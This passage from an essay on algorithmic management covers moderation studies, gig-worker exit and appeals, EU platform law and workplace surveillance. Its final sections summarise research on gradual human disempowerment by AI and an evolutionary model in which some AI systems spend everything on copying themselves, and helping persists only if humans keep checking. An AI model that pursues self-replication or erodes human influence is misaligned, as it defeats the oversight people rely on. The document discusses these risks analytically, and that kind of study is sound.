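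Platforms can also state the rules before anyone breaks them. J. Nathan Matias tested this with moderators of Reddit's science forum, which had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days they posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Matias (2016) reports in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* that posting the rules raised the number of comments from newcomers by 70% and the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by 8 percentage points.

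In the previous month, moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments, so 100 comments would include 48 acceptable ones. With the rules posted, there would be 170 comments instead of 100, and 56% of them, or about 95, would be acceptable. Moderators would also have about 75 to remove instead of 52, so clear rules don't necessarily mean less work. Matias could observe only people who commented, and so could not tell whether the rules changed how people wrote or attracted people already inclined to follow them. Still, the result counts against the idea that rules must scare people off.

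### Going quiet and writing in code

Zhou and colleagues treat a sharp fall in posting as self-censorship, though the person may have lost interest or moved to another site. The average probability of such a fall was 14.5% after a removal for harmful or illegal content and 8.1% after a removal for a formatting mistake. If most people in the first group had posted real threats, their silence was the rule's intended effect, but if the software had misread some of their posts, those people lost the chance to say things that were allowed.

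People can also fall silent without being punished. In a 2016 study that Zhou and colleagues cite, Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance, even though reading those articles was legal. Fear of losing an account is presumably milder than fear of state surveillance.

Some users respond to automated moderation by changing their spelling rather than their subject. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who worry that software will suppress videos containing words such as "lesbian" or "dead". They write "le$bean" for "lesbian" and "yt" for "white". This is usually called algospeak. A spelling strange enough to fool the software may also confuse readers, and *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) studies this trade-off.

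Algospeak is hard to place among the three views of algorithmic management. It looks like resistance because people use it to keep talking about what they wanted to talk about, but a woman who writes "le$bean" may be obeying a ban that doesn't exist. Some users also choose these spellings so that only certain people will understand them, which may have nothing to do with fear.

Harmful content can also become harder to control when users disguise it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe research on what happened after Instagram stopped showing search results for 17 tags that promoted eating disorders. Users invented variant spellings, used them more often than the originals, and attached them to more harmful posts. Anyone counting only the original tags would have thought the policy had worked.

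### Where banned users go

After Reddit banned several hate-based forums in 2015, former members who stayed on the site cut their hate speech by at least 80%, according to research that Srinivasan and colleagues summarize. In 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 more forums. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that 15.6% of the affected users abandoned the site. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that those who remained became 4.1% less toxic on average, while about 5% of all the affected users became much more toxic.

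The same people changed their behaviour in both cases, so sorting alone doesn't explain the change. They may still have been adapting to new surroundings. Someone who used slurs in a forum that applauded them may not use them in a gardening forum, and might start again if the old forum reopened.

Some of those who left probably went to Voat, a site similar to Reddit with looser rules. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, found that toxicity in Voat's general-interest communities doubled as people arrived after Reddit's bans. In most months fewer than 5% of the newcomers reached central positions, so their influence came mainly from their numbers. The existing members may have adapted or left.

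A site can become less toxic after a ban even if its original users as a whole do not, as this example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose a ban affects 1,000 people. The 156 who will leave average 30 out of 100 for toxicity, and the 844 who will stay average 20, so the overall average is 21.6. After the ban, those who stay become 4.1% less toxic and average 19.2. The site's average has fallen by 11%, and more than half of that fall comes from the more toxic users leaving. If those who left become a fifth more toxic on their new site and average 36, the average for all 1,000 is 21.8, slightly higher than before the ban.

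A ban can still be useful even if the average does not change. The places banned users move to tend to attract smaller or more fragmented audiences, according to *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024), so fewer people may see the abuse, and its targets may never come across it.

Nobody has measured departure well, because few studies can follow a person between sites. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), which examines talk on Voat about moving there from Reddit, cannot match accounts across the two sites. It found that such talk and actual activity on Voat could change independently after an intervention, so counting people who say they are leaving is a poor way to measure who leaves.

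### When Meta loosened its rules

Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that in January 2025 Meta limited its automated moderation to severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and would review lesser ones only after someone reported them. Meta also narrowed its rules, so that users could, for example, call gay people mentally ill (Fortune, 2025). If people had only been adapting to the software, abuse should have returned.

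The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked for this in comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The counts of threats and hateful comments below come from Hutchinson (2026), *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, and the totals come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The rates are the counts divided by the totals.

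| | Six months before | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments examined | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times |
| Violent threats per 10,000 comments | 8 | 14 | 1.7 times |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times |
| Hateful comments per 10,000 | 31 | 54 | 1.7 times |

The fourfold rise in threats is what matters to a member of Congress, but the rate, which rose much less, is a better measure of whether people changed. Even that smaller rise may have little to do with changes in what people wrote. Before January 2025, Meta's software deleted many abusive comments before anyone outside the company could count them, so visible threats would have increased once the deletions stopped even if users had kept writing the same things. Politics also changed, since the first period included a presidential election and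 most of the second fell under a new president.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar jump on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress. JNS's opinion article *The data makes it undeniable* reports a rise from 6.5 antisemitic comments a day before the change to 29.9 afterwards. Meta rejects the claim, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. All these figures count comments rather than the people who wrote them, so they can't show whether formerly careful users had relaxed, new abusers had arrived, or the same abusers had become visible.

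If Meta has kept the comments it deleted, it could test whether strikes have a lasting effect on what people write. It would need to run one unchanged classifier over everything a fixed group of users wrote before and after the rules changed. If people who received strikes in 2024 stayed within the old rules through 2025, that would suggest a lasting effect. If they returned to their old ways within weeks, the strikes had only held them back.

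People still used coded language after the change. In *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, Christopher describes a Facebook image found after the November 2026 midterm elections. It showed a sniper and was captioned "Vote from the rooftops", a euphemism for taking up arms. The caption may have been an attempt to get past the moderation software, since Meta still treated severe violations as a priority, or it may just have been a slogan the group liked.

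### Is this kind of compliance good?

People who hold the performance view argue that removing abuse leaves everyone else freer to speak. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in 2019, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026). Until 2025, Meta stated in its policy that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". After Meta changed the policy, 77% of respondents to a user survey felt less safe expressing themselves freely, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta maintained that its new policy had minimal effect. People who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer the survey.

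Deletion can also improve other people's behaviour. When Facebook deleted a comment in a thread with 20 or fewer comments, other participants later broke the rules less often too. Moderation may also reduce harm offline. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites research linking a German law on removing illegal posts to fewer hate crimes. If moderation does prevent assaults, that is valuable even if nobody's opinions change.

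Grüning and Katsaros's own results give less support to the claim that moderation draws people into conversation. They ran two randomized trials, each with 100,000 members of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which software hid offensive material from half the members. The earlier trial cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The later one scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Members who saw less abuse did not visit more, post more or write less offensive material themselves in either trial, even though both trials were large enough to detect very small effects.

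The best experimental evidence does not show that hiding offensive posts makes other people more willing to talk. The trials were on Nextdoor, where members use their real names and addresses and already saw few offensive posts, so results might differ on a harsher site. The trials also hid general rudeness, and people who face threats may need more than a cleaner feed before they speak.

The first argument against automated moderation is that it deters careful people from writing posts the rules allow. If the software classifies "lesbian" as sexual, or angry dialect as a threat, the people who fall silent will mostly belong to particular groups, and their views may disappear even though nobody decided to ban them.

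Language models could reduce these errors because they can read a post alongside the rules and the conversation. But moderators often disagree about what a rule means. *The Gray Area* (2026) tests six language models on whether Reddit comments should stay up, and separates the comments that moderators disagreed about from the rest. Where people disagree, a model's accuracy depends on whose decision counts as correct. If most large sites bought the same model, people would have few other places to post a remark that one site deleted, just as argumentative applicants have fewer options when employers share hiring software.

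Automated moderation seems easiest to defend for threats and targeted harassment, where the rule is clear and careful people have little reason to come close to breaking it. It is hardest to defend for vague categories such as "toxicity", especially when violations lead to strikes, because a lot of ordinary political argument scores just below the threshold.

### Telling rule-keeping from fear

Counts of violations fall whether people follow the rules, fall silent, write in code or leave. Other measures can separate these.

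| What people are doing | Permitted posts near the line | Posts whose meaning breaks the rules, as judged by people | The same person's posts on other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the rules | About as many as before | Fewer | About the same, or fewer violations |
| Holding back out of fear | Fewer | Fewer | More outspoken where the rules are looser |
| Writing in code | About as many as before | About as many, but the software misses them | Plain spelling where there is no filter |
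| Leaving | None from those who left | None from those who left | The same or worse |

No study covers all three outcomes. The Facebook research shows that total commenting probably recovered, but that total doesn't distinguish people who stopped mentioning politics and went back to posting about football from people who kept arguing politely.

To help distinguish rule-keeping from silence, a platform could show a random group of users exactly which kinds of post it removes, with examples of removed and permitted posts, and leave the penalties unchanged. People who were holding back out of fear should then write more permitted posts about sensitive subjects, while people who were already following the rules should change little. Matias found that newcomers wrote more once they could see the rules, which is consistent with earlier fear of breaking them, though they may just have been attracted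 to a forum that seemed well run.

Trials without a penalty test whether people change their behaviour without fear of punishment. In a large Twitter trial that Grüning and Katsaros describe, the site asked people to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. They could still send the replies, but they sent fewer and later wrote fewer offensive tweets. But reminders don't always work. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports a test of seven kinds of message on 4,081 people using an imitation newsfeed. None changed how much people engaged with harmful content.

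To observe people who say nothing, researchers have to recruit them before the discussion starts. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* recruited and surveyed volunteers, then randomly assigned them to six Reddit communities: two with civility moderation, two that paid people to take part and two with neither. With surveys before and after the four weeks of discussion, researchers could ask silent members whether they had nothing to say or were afraid to say it. A later survey could show whether they had become more cautious elsewhere, such as at work or with friends.

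## Can people still refuse, appeal or leave?

People who stay silent in a forum or never turn down a trip may have no complaint, or they may think complaining isn't worth the risk or trouble. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a firm, a school or a political party gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A courier can exit by moving to another app, or use voice by appealing, striking or suing. Turning down a single job is a little of both, since the courier refuses the job but stays on the platform.

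Exit and voice both limit how bad a worker's terms can get. Suppose a rule costs a worker L dollars a week, perhaps because it pushes them into trips that lose money. Leaving would cost them the equivalent of E dollars a week. Contesting the rule would cost c dollars a week in time and risk, and would succeed with probability p, so it is worth trying if L is more than c ÷ p. The worker will put up with the rule only while

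L < E and L < c ÷ p

Suppose leaving would cost a worker $60 a week, and an appeal costs $10 and works one time in ten. The worker will tolerate a rule that costs them up to $60. If appeals work half the time, they will tolerate only $20. A platform can therefore keep people on terms that seriously hurt them only if leaving and appealing are both expensive. Selection for compliant people depends on the same condition, because people who can leave or object cheaply have little reason to comply against their own interest.

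Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain the loudest, are often the first to leave. Some monopolies are better off when these people go. If a ride-hailing company's choosiest drivers can move to another app but drivers behind on their rent can't, the company may be left with people who will accept worse terms.

### Leaving for another app

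The easiest way to exit is to work for several apps at once. A courier with two apps open can turn down a $5 order on one to take a $9 order on the other. But this requires a second app with enough work, which barely existed in Platform X's city. Loyalty schemes also make it harder to split time between apps. A driver who divided the month equally between two apps that scored hours as Platform X did would have had low priority on both.

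Workers who rely on one platform for most of their income are the least able to leave, as van Doorn found among couriers and cleaners. Even the freelancers Rahman studied who didn't depend on their platform had little success finding similar work elsewhere.

Ratings make leaving more expensive, because workers usually can't take them along. Suppose a freelancer earns $30 an hour on one site. A rival site pays established freelancers the same, but newcomers without ratings earn only $18 an hour for their first 200 hours. Moving would cost the freelancer $2,400. If they expect to work another 1,200 hours, the first site could cut their pay by almost $2 an hour before leaving would make them better off.

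The EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on app-based work, gives workers a right to take their ratings and reviews to another platform. The new platform doesn't have to take the ratings into account, and may have good reason not to. On the site that Rahman studied, nearly everyone had close to five stars, so a new client would have learned very little from an imported rating.

Leaving also helps people less when the alternatives use the same software. An applicant rejected by one employer gains little from applying to another that uses the same hiring model.

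### Refusing together

Individual couriers rarely refuse much work. In records from the Chinese platform Meituan, couriers accepted 89.1% of offers (*Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery*, 2025). Over eight days, 30.7% of them never declined an offer, and the median courier declined four. Perhaps most of the offers were good, but ride-hailing drivers in a dozen countries told the campaign group Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

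In 2019 two DoorDash couriers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called Decline Now. They had concluded that when a courier refused an order, DoorDash offered it to someone else for slightly more, often about 25 cents. They used Facebook groups to ask couriers to refuse every order that paid less than $7. A courier who refused alone gained nothing, since the higher pay went to whoever got the next offer, so the campaign could work only if many people joined.

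A mathematical model of the campaign shows how many. It makes these assumptions:

- One order arrives each minute, and the platform offers it to a random courier who is free.
- Each order starts at $4. After a refusal, the platform adds 25 cents and again picks a free courier at random.
- Members of the campaign refuse anything below $7, and everyone else accepts whatever comes.
- A delivery takes 30 minutes and costs the courier $3.60, for six miles at 60 cents a mile.

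An order reaches $7 only after 12 refusals, so a member gets it at that price only if all 13 offers go to members. If q is the share of members among the free couriers, the chance of this is q¹³. That is about one in 8,000 when members are half of the free couriers, and about one in four when they are 90%. Couriers who accept everything are soon busy, which leaves mostly members free and improves the odds.

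If there are too few couriers to deliver all the orders, members always earn more than other couriers. They make two deliveries an hour at $7 each instead of $4, so they earn $6 more an hour. Other couriers gain nothing, because no one else is free to refuse an order before it reaches them.

The result changes when there are more couriers than the orders can keep busy. The table shows it for a large city with one and a half times as many couriers as needed, if half of them join.

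| | Deliveries an hour | Average pay per delivery | Left after costs, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no campaign | 1.33 | $4.00 | $0.53 |
| Members of the campaign | 0.79 | $7.00 | $2.67 |
| Couriers who accept everything | 1.88 | $5.18 | $2.97 |

The campaign makes everyone better off, but workers who ignore it gain the most. They get more than twice as many deliveries as members, at prices that members' refusals have raised. Each member could gain 30 cents an hour by quietly ignoring the campaign too, but if enough of them did, pay would fall back to $4.

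On the same assumptions, members earn more than non-members once they make up about 57% of couriers. If there are only 1.2 times as many couriers as needed, about 23% is enough. If there are three times as many as needed, non-members earn more however many couriers join. This is a serious problem for real campaigns, since platforms often have far more workers than jobs. In one large Asian city, 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers were available for fewer than 75 jobs. The share needed is smaller if a platform offers each order only to the few nearest couriers, as platforms probably do.

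Members could also work in shifts to reduce the number of couriers on the road. If 60 of 100 couriers belong to the campaign and split into two shifts, only 70 couriers will be out at a time. But only 30 of them will be members, so fewer people will be there to refuse low offers. In the model, shifts are worthwhile only for large groups. They would also take much more organizing than an agreement to refuse.

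The model leaves out any penalty for refusing, such as a loss of priority under DoorDash's points scheme. It also assumes that couriers believe each refusal raises the pay. That belief has some support. James Farrar, who founded Worker Info Exchange, reported turning down a Deliveroo job in Britain for 90 minutes while the offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20.

Couriers in one Facebook group also ran a test. Those who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before costs, and those who declined low-paying ones made $21.15. This is evidence that being selective raises a courier's earnings, but it doesn't show that acting together does, because a courier who takes only the better-paid orders would earn more even if nobody else refused any.

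Software can penalise workers for collective action even if no manager decides to. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Riders who expect this penalty may not strike, and the platform would then record only that they had turned up.

### Appealing to a person

In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli). An appeal is worth making if decisions are wrong this often. The survey probably missed many people who lost their accounts and moved on to other work, so the share cleared among all deactivated workers may be lower.

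In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from letting software alone make decisions that greatly affect people. A person must meaningfully review such decisions, and those affected must be able to challenge them. The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their data, which allowed Binns and colleagues to audit Uber's pay in Britain.

Drivers' requests for their data led to one of the largest fines under this law. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French Uber drivers ask how algorithms had affected their work. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator, the French human rights league complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator took the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and it fined Uber €825 million in August 2026.

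The Dutch regulator's case against Uber concerned account closures between 2018 and 2022. The regulator found that Uber's software, with no human involvement, had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and had temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary ones were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines are still unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

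Whatever the courts decide, the drivers waited six years for a ruling. Since the typical ride-hailing driver stays for less than six months, most of those who complained have probably stopped driving for Uber. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation, which could still help them. But a right that takes six years to enforce does little to help someone contest a deactivation when their rent is due next week. Its main value is in what companies will do to avoid another fine.

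### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The Platform Work Directive covers about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. It presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed.

Under the directive, platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can contest important decisions and have a person review them. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and they must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. They must also give workers a private channel to talk to one another, which would make a campaign like Decline Now easier to organize.

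EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws through which the EU directive on platform work mainly takes effect. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed them. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said that France would be late. After the deadline, the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) added Lithuania to the list. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

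On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers. Unions also worry that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

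In June 2026 the Lithuanian government was still divided over whether to let software set the price of a ride or delivery, according to LRT's *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* (2026). Platforms there don't have to pay self-employed workers the minimum wage, so a worker's right to contest a decision may matter less than how the software sets pay.

Outside Europe, the main development is a treaty on platform work that the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted in 2026. It will bind only countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify it because it would set a minimum standard for gig workers worldwide.

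### Why do European firms punish less by software?

Most people managed by software are ordinary employees, whom the Platform Work Directive doesn't cover. Between June and August 2024, the OECD surveyed middle managers at 6,047 firms in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain about workplaces of at least 20 people. The results below come from Stan (2026), *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*.

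| Share of firms that use software to | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |

Between 76% and 81% of firms in the four European countries used some software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 90% in the United States. But the European firms typically used it for three to five of the 15 purposes the OECD asked about, while more than three-quarters of American firms used it for ten or more.

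The OECD attributes the gap to regulation, which probably explains much of it. The GDPR had applied for six years by then, and dismissing someone is generally harder in Europe than in the United States. In Germany, staff councils have a legal say over technology that monitors workers. The newer EU laws can't explain the gap, because the EU had not yet adopted the Platform Work Directive, and the main duties in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, did not yet apply.

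Other results are harder to explain by law alone. European firms also rarely use software to reward people, though laws against unfair punishment don't forbid this. Rewards may depend on the same monitoring that the law restricts, but European managers might also dislike running a workplace this way. In Japan, where EU law doesn't apply, only 1% of firms used software to sanction workers, though this could be because Japanese courts make dismissal difficult. European managers who know that automated punishment may be illegal also have a reason not to report it in a survey.

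Comparing firms in the same country before and after a change in the law would be more convincing. The next opportunity may be the Quality Jobs Act, a law the Commission is preparing that would include a chapter on algorithmic management in ordinary jobs. According to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), the commissioner in charge, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it will not protect anyone for some time.

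Aloisi and De Stefano think existing law leaves a gap that the act should fill. The AI Act doesn't cover software that isn't AI, and the OECD found that most of the tools in its survey aren't AI. A system can comply with data protection rules and still set impossible targets. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess a system's risks before introducing it, and to suspend it if it does harm. They also want unions to bargain over its design, since workers who hear about new software shortly before it is installed have no real influence.

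An OECD experiment in three German firms found that firms could consult workers without losing the productivity gains from new technology, and that consultation improved job quality. This weakens the argument that consultation slows firms down. But German managers are used to dealing with works councils, and firms that volunteer for such an experiment probably get on better with their staff than most. The result may not hold where managers are free to ignore what workers say. The experiment tested consultation rather than bargaining, so it supports the case for bargaining only indirectly.

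### Cost, fraud and flexibility

Companies' strongest objection to these rules concerns fraud. Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Someone who uses a stolen account or threatens passengers needs to be stopped within minutes, and a human reviewer may take days. A platform could meet much of this concern by blocking the account at once, having a person check the case within hours, and compensating drivers blocked by mistake. This would still be a problem under the Dutch regulator's reading of the GDPR, because the regulator also objected to temporary blocks.

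Disclosing the criteria can also make a system easier to game, as the Kenyan phone experiment showed. But workers can contest a decision without knowing every weight in the formula. For example, a driver accused of taking a detour mainly needs to know which trip is in question.

The work involved in human review is easier to estimate. Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected, and says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At an hour each, one reviewer could handle those cases in about three weeks. Suspected fraud presumably produced far more cases, so reviewing every deactivation would take longer. But if software makes mistakes as often as the Texas survey suggests, those mistakes already cost workers income while they wait for a correction.

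Platforms also argue that workers would lose their flexibility. Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reported that Uber responded to the directive by calling for national laws that protect platform workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer". The study by Chen, Chevalier and colleagues supports the claim that drivers value choosing their hours. But the directive's presumption of employment depends on whether the platform controls the work, so a company that wants to keep its workers self-employed could give up some control. The Californian delivery platform that hired its contractors also kept their schedules flexible.

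Independence is worth less when the pay is low. Most French delivery platforms treat their workers as self-employed. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned under €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the minimum wage.

### When a right has consequences

A law can take a long time to change what a company does. In 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees. A year later the government passed the Rider Law, which gave food couriers employee status and set rules on algorithmic transparency. Some companies changed their practices, but Glovo, the largest, kept using self-employed riders, according to EUobserver.

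Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes research that found Glovo changed its app to evade the law, with little effect on its control over riders. The research also found signs that the company condoned rented accounts, which let undocumented migrants work. Workers, unions, labour inspectors and even middle managers knew about these problems, but a year after the law took effect nobody had penalized the company.

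Fines followed, and in December 2024 Glovo announced that it would employ its riders in Spain. Spanish authorities are still seeking about €450 million from it in unpaid contributions and fines. The riders' legal rights were much the same in 2022 as in 2024, but ignoring them had become more expensive. The Platform Work Directive may therefore do little for couriers in countries that pass the required laws but don't fund inspectors or impose penalties, and it does even less in countries that haven't passed them.

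## What follows for human agency as AI enters more institutions

Gig platforms, hiring software, credit scores and content moderation each govern one part of a person's life. A courier who refuses most offers can still have a good credit score, and someone who loses a Facebook account can still find a job. If AI also ran schools, benefits offices, courts and most firms, the effects might add up across a whole life, though having more systems would not be enough on its own to cause this.

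### What would make the effects add up

Employers that share hiring software tend to reject the same people, and the same could happen across schools, courts and benefits offices that shared a model. The four kinds of system now reward different things, such as accepting trips, sounding right in an interview and paying on time. They probably favor different people, so together they may select only weakly for general compliance. A single model that scored people for every purpose could select for it much more strongly.

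Sharing records between institutions would make each refusal more expensive. Suppose a benefits office cuts a claimant's payment by $50 a month for turning down a job placement. If taking the placement would cost the claimant $100 a month in childcare, refusing is still cheaper. But if a landlord, a bank and a college can see the refusal, and each then offers terms $30 a month worse, refusing costs $140 and the claimant will take the placement, even though the benefits office has not changed its rule. Credit reports already work a little like this, because landlords and insurers use records that lenders supply, but old debts eventually drop off them.

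Gig workers who dislike an app can leave, and much of the sorting described so far happens this way. Pupils and defendants can't leave, and benefits claimants can leave only by giving up the money. In compulsory institutions, less of the sorting would therefore happen through people leaving, and those who disliked the rules would have to adapt or keep being penalized. Schools matter most here because they teach the same children for ten years or more, while their habits are still forming.

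Software may also learn what is normal from the people who go along with it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine hospitals where radiologists confirm an AI's suggestions and the AI then learns from those confirmations. In this scenario, junior doctors pick up the AI's way of reading scans, senior doctors get out of practice, and both catch fewer of the AI's errors.

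That loop is hypothetical, but health insurance shows how it could start. In a survey of privately insured Americans reported in Unell's *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (2026), only about half of those with a denied claim or request appealed. Potter's *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers in which patients who appealed won roughly half the time. The two sources cover different patients, but their figures can be combined as an illustration. Of 1,000 denials, 500 would be appealed, and the insurer would later admit that 250 of those were wrong. If the other 500 were wrong equally often, another 250 mistakes would go unchallenged.

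If an insurer trained a model on these records and counted every denial that wasn't overturned as correct, a third of those 750 denials would be wrong. The real share may be lower, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases. But the insurer looks more accurate when patients are more compliant, and if nobody appealed, its records would show no mistakes.

Trivedi and colleagues also give a reason why such effects might not keep building up. They argue that an arrangement works only while people accept it, and that people without a say in decisions that affect them tend to resist, find ways around the rules or withdraw.

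### Gradual disempowerment

A broader argument is that people could lose influence over institutions even if nobody's character changed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make it in roughly these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also do so because they can't run without people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.
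3. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks, competition pushes firms and governments to use it instead. Those that hold out lose ground to those that don't.
4. People then lose both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.
5. The systems may fail to correct one another. Companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying, for example. If the state shares out the income from AI, it gains power over the people who depend on the payments.
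6. In the end people may be unable to influence what happens to them, or even to secure basic necessities, and they may have no way back.

The closest evidence for the fourth step comes from states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Rich countries also support pensioners who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire too. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether rights can outlast the state's need for its citizens' taxes and work, which helped to produce those rights. No country has tested this yet.

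Selection for compliance would fit into the second step, before AI replaces anyone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply laws with some discretion and that soldiers and police can refuse orders. Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers, and 20 of them would refuse to carry out an unlawful cut. If software rates caseworkers by how often they follow its recommendations, those 20 may be the first to leave. The office could then make the cut without replacing anyone with AI.

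The paper's main argument doesn't depend on whether algorithmic management selects for compliant people. If the office replaced all 100 caseworkers with software, it would no longer matter how many of them had been willing to refuse. Even very stubborn people would lose their bargaining power once nobody needed their work. Evidence that gig platforms select for compliance would add little support to the argument, and contrary evidence would not refute it. Compliance matters mainly during the transition, when people can still stop something by refusing.

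### Who bothers to check?

People can keep some influence over AI by checking how it behaves and supporting only the systems that behave well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model of evolution to show why people might stop doing this.

In the model, some AI systems spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Now and then a shared failure hits a whole family of systems, which may then need people to restore it. If people mostly restore the helpful systems, being helpful can pay off. But someone has to find out which systems are helpful, and that takes effort. So the model has two types of people, those who check and those who help any system alike. Each type passes its behaviour on to its descendants, and its population grows at its own rate. The checkers' advantage in growth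 is

κ × b − c

- b is what helpful AI adds to people's growth.
- κ is the share of that benefit that only the checkers receive.
- c is the cost of checking.

If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, κ is 0 and the checkers are always behind by c, so they gradually disappear and the AI systems then have no reason to help. If κ is above 0, the result depends on how many people check at the start, because b is zero until enough of them do. Suppose checking lowers checkers' growth by 1 percentage point, helpful AI adds 4 points when everyone checks, and κ is one half. The checkers are then 1 point ahead when everyone checks. When few people do, b is zero and the checkers are 1 point behind, so checking dies out.

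This model of how AI systems might evolve makes strong assumptions, including that people's willingness to check is inherited and that AI systems adjust at once to whatever behaviour spreads them fastest. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The process could also be very slow. If people who check had a disadvantage of 1 percentage point per generation, they would fall from half of the population to 27% after 100 generations, which is at least 2,500 years.

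People's incentives to challenge automated decisions could matter much sooner than any evolution toward compliance. A claimant who spends ten hours proving that a benefits model miscounts part-time wages may get the error corrected for thousands of others who did none of the work. Winning an ordinary appeal brings the claimant money, but investigating the whole system brings almost no personal reward, so institutions may need to pay people to do it.

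### The case that AI gives people more choice

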